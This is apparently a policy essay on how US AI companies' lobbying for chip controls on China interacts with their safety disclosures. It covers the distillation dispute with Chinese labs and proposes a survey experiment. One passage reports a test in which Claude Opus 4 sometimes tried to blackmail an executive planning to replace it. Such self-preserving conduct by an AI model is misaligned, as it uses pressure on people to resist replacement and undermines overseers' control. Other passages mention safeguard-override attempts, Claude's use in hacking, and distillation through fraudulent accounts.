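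This suggests that talk about beating China could make cooperation on safety harder even if Beijing believes a system card. Suppose Chinese leaders privately accept that an American company is careful, and they want to cooperate on safety. If American companies have publicly said they are winning, the Chinese public may still see cooperation as defeat. The experiment measured how Chinese people judged their own government, so it can't show that such talk changes their beliefs about American intentions. It also concerned tariffs, where talk of winning and losing was already common.

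Chinese leaders seem to have reason to care about how a dispute looks at home. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) gave Chinese respondents scenarios about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but vague tough talk could raise approval even when no action followed. Chinese officials may therefore respond harshly to an American company's advocacy because harsh words are popular, so their response may be an unreliable measure of how threatened they feel.

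### From survey respondents to officials

Members of the public have less information than officials and much less practice at interpreting foreign governments, but this may affect their responses to signals less than one would expect. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* cites an earlier study in which very senior political figures responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. In Powers and Strange's experiment, think-tank staff and the public also differed more in the size of their reactions than in the direction.

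Officials usually work in groups, however, and groups can behave differently from individuals. In a large experiment listed on Kertzer's research page, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. A ministry that discusses American AI in committees might therefore react only slightly to a system card. It might also react only slightly to a company's lobbying, so the difference between groups and individuals does not by itself make advocacy more damaging. The experiment does suggest that first impressions matter, and a company that Chinese officials first heard of in connection with chip controls may find that impression hard to change.

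The larger gap is that none of these experiments had a company as the sender, so they can't settle whether people would react to a company as they do to a state. Respondents might separate a company's account of its own models from its requests to Washington more easily than people separated one country's aid from its leaders' speeches. If so, these experiments overstate the damage. But if respondents see the company as part of the American state, they might react much as they would to a government.

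### A direct test

No experiment appears to have varied both an AI company's advocacy and its safety disclosures, in China or anywhere else. Research on how talk of an AI race affects opinion, or on how much people trust foreign AI companies, could help answer part of the question. But an experiment that varies only one of the two messages can't show whether that message changes the effect of the other.

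A direct test would need at least four groups of Chinese respondents, all of whom read about the same American AI company:

- One group reads a safety disclosure and a submission to Washington in favour of chip controls on China.
- Another reads the disclosure and a submission on a neutral subject, such as electricity supply for data centres.
- Another reads an ordinary product description and the submission on chip controls.
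- The last reads the product description and the neutral submission.

The neutral documents should be about as long and technical as the ones they replace, and the researchers should vary the order in which people read them. All respondents should receive the same short account of current US export controls. Otherwise some might first learn from the submission that the controls exist, and the researchers would mistake a reaction to US policy for a reaction to the company.

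Respondents would then give separate probabilities that the model is safe, that the company reports its tests honestly, and that the US government would use a lead in AI to subdue China, because a single question about trust would mix these up. It would also help to ask whether China should join the company in safety testing or slow its own development in return for similar American steps, since Powers and Strange found that people's opinions could change without their becoming more willing to make concessions.

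The main result would be the difference between two differences. Let *B* be a group's average belief, with the first subscript 1 if the group read the disclosure and the second 1 if it read the submission on chips. Then the quantity to estimate is

(*B*₁₁ − *B*₀₁) − (*B*₁₀ − *B*₀₀).

The first bracket is the disclosure's effect when the company also lobbies against China, and the second is its effect when the company does not. A clearly negative result would mean that advocacy weakens the disclosure's own effect, and a result near zero would mean that it does not.

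It is best to convert the probabilities to log odds (the logarithm of the odds) before averaging them. With the ratios from the earlier example, the quantity is then exactly zero if the card keeps its ratio of 2, and about −0.5 if the ratio falls to 1.2. In percentage points, the same cases would give −1 and −13, so the result could be slightly negative even though the card was just as persuasive as before.

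Detecting a difference between two differences takes many respondents. The researchers would need about 1,850 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 13 percentage points between the two, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if they asked a yes-or-no question on which opinion was evenly split. Asking for a probability instead could cut this to about 460, if the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. A sample of that size might be feasible with Chinese researchers and policy analysts, but probably not with officials. The survey should also record each person's field. Lin and Ralston expected security specialists to find a rival more threatening than regional specialists do, because security specialists tend to see it in terms of competition between great powers.

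Two more groups would make the test more useful. One would read the disclosure together with a submission on chip controls from a different American company. If that submission reduced reassurance as much as the original company's did, the problem would be what the lobbying suggests about American AI in general, and a single company could do little about it by not lobbying. The other group would read the disclosure and the original company's submission, along with confirmation of the disclosure's claims from an outside evaluator with access to the model. If the disclosure then reassured readers again, companies could perhaps keep lobbying and preserve the reassurance their disclosures offer through better verification.

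Naming a real company would make the scenario more realistic, but many Chinese AI specialists already know what the leading American companies have said about China. That knowledge would also affect the groups that read a neutral submission, so the experiment would understate the effect of advocacy. An invented company avoids this problem, though people may care less about what it says. Researchers could use both, and ask respondents at the start what they already know about the real company's position on chips.

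## What the companies have asked Washington to do about chips

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic repeatedly asked Washington to keep more American chips out of China. OpenAI also wanted China shut out, but put more weight on selling American AI to other countries. Google complained that export controls burdened its cloud business, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, wanted fewer controls. Officials in Beijing would be wrong to treat all American AI companies as a single anti-China lobby.

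### An advertisement and an essay

The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models and had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of how the idea of a race with China spread, a code in the advertisement led readers to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. Scale was not a frontier developer, so it offered little reassurance about safety that the advertisement could undermine, but a Chinese reader could easily have taken the advertisement for the industry's view.

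Later that month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tighter and better enforced chip controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to American ones on some tasks at lower cost, which raised the question of whether the controls were working. Amodei thought they were. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China obtained the chips, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might turn that lead into a "durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI.

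Amodei was careful about whom this argument targeted. The essay describes DeepSeek's researchers as curious people who want to make useful technology, but "beholden to an authoritarian government". A footnote adds that the aim is to stop China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. The footnote might reassure a Chinese reader who believed it. But the same chips serve military, scientific and medical purposes, and the main text puts no end date on the American lead. Beijing might fear that America would do with a lead what Amodei fears China would do, which makes the essay a good example of the security dilemma.

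### The submissions of 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked for public input on an AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google a week later. All three adopted some of the language of Trump's January order, which called for American "dominance" in AI. A foreign reader can't easily tell whether the word expresses a company's own aim or is just a courtesy to the White House. Amodei's essay, which the government hadn't requested, is probably better evidence of what Anthropic's leadership thought.

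Anthropic (2025) made the most detailed requests on chips. Some of them concerned the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. Anthropic asked the government to:

- control the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within the existing limits;
- require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies;
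- reconsider and lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which stood at 1,700 of Nvidia's H100, worth about $40 million;
- give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

The request about the H20 rested on the chip's usefulness for training. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text, which helps with later training because developers increasingly improve models by having them write many attempted answers and rewarding the good ones. Anthropic also made a broader security argument that controls would slow "adversarial development of powerful AI" and preserve a lasting American lead.

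OpenAI's submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), focused more on markets. It proposed keeping the three tiers but opening the top one to any country that committed to democratic principles in its use of AI and posed little risk of leaking chips. Countries in that tier would have no national caps on computing power. OpenAI also wanted a coordinated worldwide ban on Chinese AI infrastructure, such as Huawei's chips, and no access to "democratic AI systems" for China and a few countries aligned with it. It said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and was building "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in support of every proposal.

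One of those proposals arguably weakens the reassurance OpenAI's safety disclosures offer more than anything it wrote about chips. OpenAI asked Washington to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, and proposed voluntary cooperation with federal testers instead. It gave California's SB 1047 as an example. That bill, which never became law, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. OpenAI argued partly that state laws handicap American companies against Chinese ones. A Chinese reader who thinks OpenAI is hostile to China can still believe its test results. That reader would find it harder to ignore a request for freedom from binding safety rules, because the request bears on how OpenAI would behave if testing became inconvenient.

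OpenAI's list of democratic principles also included preventing governments from using AI "to threaten or coerce other states". This would reassure Beijing if it bound Washington, but OpenAI expected the US government itself to set out the principles.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025) asked for "balanced" controls and warned that the Diffusion Rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Google supported better funding for the Bureau and more work against smuggling. It did not name China when discussing export controls, though it did when discussing patents. Its language on China was far milder than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But Google also wrote that AI policy had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks", which can give a foreign reader a reason to doubt its caution even though it was polite about China.

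Other companies disliked the Diffusion Rule too. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the trade group TechNet called export controls vital and asked the administration to review the rule. Fortune (2025) compared the submissions and noted that Anthropic was unusual in wanting to make the rule stricter.

Anthropic returned to the subject on 29 April with its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and predicted that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that American developers were increasing the computing power used in training fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates the gap would grow more than fourfold in three years. Anthropic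 took this as a sign that the controls worked. But it dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, about a year before the first sweeping controls on AI chips, so the controls may have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it.

### Anthropic's testimony to Congress

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asked Congress to maintain and strengthen the chip controls, pay for government testing of models, and speed up the use of AI in federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies. He made these requests in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, his testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June. Clark argued that America could win the AI race, but that winning would not be enough unless developers also got safety right. He also said that China's AI will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism" whatever the people building it want, which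 would mean that nothing a Chinese developer did could change Anthropic's mind.

Clark used Anthropic's safety tests to support this. On 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, an updated version of R1 refused to answer only 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. But on tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1 scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. Because R1 refused less often but was also much less capable, these figures alone do not show which company's model posed the greater risk.

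Clark also described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at an invented company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, then added that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Clark was candid about Claude but had less evidence for the claim about China, mainly R1's low refusal rate and the fact that DeepSeek had published no policy on testing for dangerous behaviour.

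On 2 December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security went further. Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, asked senators to keep Nvidia's newest generation of chips, called Blackwell, out of China, along with chips close to it in performance, such as the H200. Chhabra also wanted:

- countrywide restrictions on chipmaking equipment, with allies matching American rules and Chinese factories losing access to foreign servicing and components;
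- an end to the use of Chinese tools in American chip factories;
- limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and of frontier models.

Chhabra told the senators that the Communist Party did not seek coexistence but "run-the-table dominance", then made recommendations meant "to maintain and extend American dominance in AI". Chhabra also said the contest was between systems of government, not between peoples. That distinction might matter to Chinese readers in general but would hardly comfort a Chinese government official. The security argument relied partly on an incident that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. The company believed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

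The most revealing request about reassurance concerned standards rather than chips. Chhabra proposed that America and its allies agree on voluntary standards for trusted AI, under which developers would test models before release and publish system cards. Chhabra said a "natural outcome" would be a stronger preference in allied markets for transparent American models.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had used safety tests, an incident report and system cards to argue for outcompeting China. In the earlier worked example, the system card lost most of its persuasive power if the official began to see it as advertising, and Chhabra's testimony for the company gives the official a reason to see it that way. The effect should be smaller for unflattering disclosures such as the blackmail experiment, which a company looking only for advertising material would not have chosen. DeepSeek had also in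 fact published less about its testing than the American companies.

In July 2026 Anthropic continued to call for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Later that month Amodei denied lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) links his denial to a debate over proposed American restrictions on Chinese AI. Anthropic had, however, asked in March 2025 for export restrictions on "certain model weights", a much narrower measure than a ban.

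*Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council on 8 September 2026. The council represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and had pushed back against stronger chip controls. Anthropic lost an ally on other issues by leaving, so its departure is slightly stronger evidence than another letter would be that it means what it says about chips. That would probably not reassure Beijing, however.

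### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia attacked the Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it, and was quick to praise the incoming president (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*). It later quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, which had written that smugglers hid chips in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and told American firms to concentrate on innovation, according to Fortune.

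Nvidia's main target later in 2025 was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer restricted chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Nvidia replied that its foreign sales took nothing away from American customers and enlarged the market for many American businesses. It called the Diffusion Rule "self-defeating" and blamed it on "doomer science fiction". Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, similarly argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

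Nvidia and Anthropic therefore disagree about what sales would do. Nvidia thinks they keep China and other countries on American technology. Chhabra thinks China will buy American chips only until it can replace them, and will use the time to catch up. In 2026 Beijing held back most H200 imports, which fits Chhabra's view that it does not want to depend on America. But if China won't buy many of the chips, allowing their sale also does less to help it catch up, which weakens the case against sales.

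Nvidia's lobbying isn't especially friendly to China either. The company told Washington that the bill's supporters would surrender America's chance to lead in AI. A Chinese official would presumably prefer to have the chips, but could see Nvidia's argument as another plan for keeping China behind.

### Did the companies move policy or follow it?

The October 2022 controls came more than two years before Amodei's essay, and industry had talked about a Chinese threat even earlier. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and asked for billions in public money. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People from the technology industry therefore had some influence on opinion, but Altman was asking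 for funding, and frontier developers campaigned publicly for chip controls only later.

Transformer, drawing on *Wired*, reports that a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the main work on the 2022 controls. One of them, Chhabra, later joined Anthropic, which now asks for more such controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, which also supported CSET, has close links with Anthropic. A shared circle of funders and researchers could explain why the company and the Biden administration thought alike, without either having persuaded the other.

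If Anthropic's later advocacy had strongly influenced Washington, most decisions should have matched its requests. The next table compares its main requests with what happened. The information about the May 2025 announcement and the revenue-sharing deal comes from an account by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

| What Anthropic asked for | When | What Washington did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls on the H20 | January and March 2025 | Restricted it in April, then licensed chip sales to China by two companies for 15 per cent of the revenue |
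| A stronger Diffusion Rule | March and April 2025 | Announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it |
| No H200-class chips for China | 2 December 2025 | Trump announced six days later that approved buyers could have the H200 |
| Less remote use of American chips by Chinese companies | 2 December 2025 | Adopted a rule in November 2026 |

Anthropic got what it wanted on the H20 for a few months, and eventually on remote access, but both decisions have other plausible explanations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) also asked the Commerce Department to limit the H20, arguing that limits would give Washington leverage in trade talks. The administration itself was interested in using chips as a bargaining tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules*. Lawmakers had complained about remote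 access for some time, and in August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in computing power between America and China, which is at least as strong as anything Anthropic had requested.

Nvidia seems to have had more success. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and criticised the GAIN AI Act, and lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill, as TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* recounts. But by 20 November, White House officials were urging Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an analysis critical of the bill, connects the administration's opposition to views Trump expressed in July. Huang may have helped form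 those views in earlier conversations, but the public record is about equally consistent with Nvidia having persuaded the government and with the government having already agreed. Part of the bill's idea also survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which requires that exports not delay American orders.

Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally, but they did not all want the same thing on chips, so the donations do not settle who influenced chip policy. Access to politicians may matter more. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a statement issued through the Senate Banking Committee that Huang had declined to testify in public in June 2026 but had attended a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren, a critic of chip sales to China, asked whether Huang had lobbied against bills to restrict them,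 but offered no evidence that he had.

Companies can also influence policy when their people enter government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and another adviser came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This kind of influence leaves few documents, so comparing companies' requests with government decisions will tend to miss it.

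Anthropic got more of what it asked for on subjects other than chips. When the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and it praised the plans for energy and for government use of AI. OpenAI had asked for much the same on energy and government use, and the administration already favoured both. Anthropic was still describing strict export controls on chips as a necessary next step.

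The record suggests that Anthropic backed an existing policy and then tried, mostly without success, to stop the Trump administration from loosening it. The company may have influenced details or helped like-minded members of Congress. Chhabra's move from the White House to Anthropic could make the company look like an arm of the American state to an official in Beijing. But in testimony in December 2025, Chhabra asked for the opposite of what the president was about to do. The testimony was therefore a poor guide to the administration's next step, though a better one to what Washington might do if Anthropic's allies there prevailed.

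## Accusations of distillation and state control against Chinese developers

The Trump administration took up the companies' accusations against Chinese developers much more readily than Anthropic's requests on chips. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said Chinese companies were training models on the outputs of American models without permission. By September three US security agencies had accused six named Chinese companies of doing this.

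### What the companies alleged

OpenAI began with a claim about state control, calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in the March 2025 submission that Lehane signed. It compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. The submission gave no evidence about who owned or directed DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were also more likely to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and OpenAI took this to reflect the Party's attitude to American intellectual property. But a company that had spent little on safeguards could produce the same kind of model.

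OpenAI also began complaining privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to Bloomberg reporting in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routing services to hide the source of their requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI also described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary of the memo by FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank.

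Eleven days later, Anthropic published detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic thought it wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies on censored topics |
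| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total. In some prompts, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked steps to learn from. In others, it had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in training. Anthropic also saw requests for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, and inferred that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. That would fit a company that obeys Chinese censorship rules, but it doesn't show that the government ordered the distillation.

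Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts against Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year (Just Security, *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, gives Google's figure as 100,000 queries, fewer than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek alone.

The largest number comes from a letter that Anthropic sent on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes its contents. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about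 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how well it showed that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belonged together.

### From company claims to government claims

Trump's adviser David Sacks also helped bring the distillation accusation to Washington. When R1 came out in January 2025, he said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. But the government's later statements closely followed what the companies had published.

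On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported about 24,000 such accounts two months earlier. TechRadar reported that the State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies as Anthropic's post. The administration may have had its own evidence, but the overlap suggests that it relied at least partly on Anthropic's.

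Anthropic's letter about Alibaba gave new momentum to the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill that Representative Michael Lawler had introduced in 2025. Existing export controls are poorly suited to distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of them, told Fortune (2026) that sending queries to a model "is not exporting the model". The bill was still in committee in June.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and Kratsios soon accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that he also defended "legitimate AI distillation" as a way to make smaller models. With this distinction, the administration could act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American businesses use.

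The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their joint advisory on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it in detail. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, and listed the models each had allegedly used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they accused Moonshot of distilling 18. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

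Some of this evidence came from the companies. The agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and repeated Anthropic's February report that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic and the three agencies are therefore not four independent sources. But the agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's post, since their advisory covers companies and models that the post does not mention.

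The government also ignored the companies' interests when it had other priorities. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. On 12 June, two days after the Alibaba letter, the same department restricted Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable models, fearing that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could employ them. In response, Anthropic disabled access to the models worldwide. The restriction would be hard to explain for an official in Beijing who thought that Washington was simply doing Anthropic's bidding.

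### What outsiders can check

Only the American companies and their partners hold the records needed to establish who sent the queries. Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests. It said the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic published one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs. It has good reasons to withhold them, since they contain customers' data and could help distillers avoid detection, but readers have to take its counts on trust.

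The market in resold access makes attribution harder. According to Lawfare, Chinese resellers, often called transfer stations, offer Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, and their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers to companies that train models. Anthropic's counts could therefore be too high, because a suspicious account may belong to a student, or too low, because a laboratory could obtain Claude's outputs without querying Claude.

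The best outside evidence is the Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents, because most of its material came from China. The review supports the general claim that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, but not the count for any particular company. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that some of the six companies distilled American models without permission, though the scale is uncertain.

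### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because distilling at large scale requires advanced chips. This reasoning makes it hard to test whether the controls work, since Anthropic could credit them if Chinese models fall behind and say distillation is hiding their effect if the models catch up. Anthropic could be right on both points, but showing that would require an estimate of how much distillation contributes, which its post doesn't give.

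Counting exchanges doesn't provide such an estimate. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions developers use in the first stage of training. But later stages use far less data, and a modest number of well-chosen worked answers can help a lot. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on how well the laboratory uses the data. It also describes other sources of Chinese progress, including smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Chinese engineers' own work matters too.

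According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory linked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to a list of American models that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those three came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1 and V3, so they can only have helped with later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Distillation may therefore have helped the original models too, but how much of that data DeepSeek used is not public.

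Anthropic also warned that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without them. This worry is reasonable, and the Chinese government has cause to share it. But it also applies to authorised distillation, unless the developer adds safeguards to the student model.

### What "state-controlled" could mean

A government might own a company, subsidise it, give it orders, have the legal power to give it orders, or buy its products. OpenAI's phrase covered at least two of these. Its argument about DeepSeek relied mostly on legal power, stressing what the Party could compel the company to do and what user data Chinese law could make it hand over.

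The most specific public evidence about DeepSeek concerns military customers. Just Security recounts that researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. US officials have also said that DeepSeek willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes a letter in which the committee's chairman called the company "CCP-backed." But DeepSeek's parent company is High-Flyer, a private investment firm, and military sales do not establish control. The Pentagon buys from Scale AI, for example, without controlling it.

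The evidence on the other companies is uneven. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and Alibaba is challenging the decision. The Commerce Department blacklisted Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. For Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, the advisory offers little beyond a general statement that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

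That wording is much weaker than OpenAI's. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that state awareness is different from state direction, and that the agencies hedged even their claim of awareness. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Three agencies with access to secret intelligence claimed less in public in September 2026 than OpenAI had claimed about DeepSeek eighteen months earlier, though they may know more than they published. But a Chinese official who knows that a company makes its own decisions would reasonably trust OpenAI less after reading its claim that the state controls that company.

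### How Beijing answered

China's Foreign Ministry replied at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, two days after the release of Kimi K3. It said that certain countries "and companies" were hyping distillation, with malicious motives, to belittle China's capacity for innovation, according to ifeng's *外交部驳斥“蒸馏论”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Phoenix Television. This is unusually direct evidence that officials hold companies, as well as Washington, responsible for the charge. The ministry's official account of a speech at the conference, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), was milder. It does not mention distillation, and says Liu invited all countries to join a new Chinese-backed AI cooperation organisation.

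The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called them "a typical form of AI hegemonism". It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry said China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused it substantive harm.

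According to a note with CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible if the ministry meant that Chinese companies had done nothing unusual, but hard to reconcile if it meant that the companies had never trained on American outputs.

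The ministry's best factual point was that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, and access to Fable was interrupted in between. That left little time to build a model around Fable's answers, though perhaps enough to improve one in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older American models, as the agencies later alleged.

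The Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory within a day. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The ministry again accused Washington of double standards, but this time it said much more about the companies. It said Washington was "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" and that some American AI companies were abusing their position by putting unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, into their user agreements. The ministry suspected that the accusations were meant to justify those terms. The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), omits this passage, so foreign readers could easily miss how much of the complaint concerned companies.

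The ministry also offered "constructive and professional discussions" through the two governments' planned dialogue, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, separately attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In the *Global Times*, Chen and Li objected that the agencies had provided no evidence. This objection is only partly fair, because the agencies described methods and listed models but did not publish records that would let a reader check their claims.

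### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's work, often without asking. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing several of them. OpenAI is especially open to this criticism because, in its March 2025 submission, it described the Party as indifferent to American intellectual property but also asked Washington to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. It argued partly that Chinese developers would otherwise gain an advantage.

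The two practices differ in that reading a public web page does not require thousands of false accounts, and a distiller uses a direct competitor's output to build a rival product. But these differences would mean little to a novelist whose books helped to train a model that now writes novels. An American company can reasonably object to fraud, but it has a weaker case when it objects to anyone learning from work they did not pay for.

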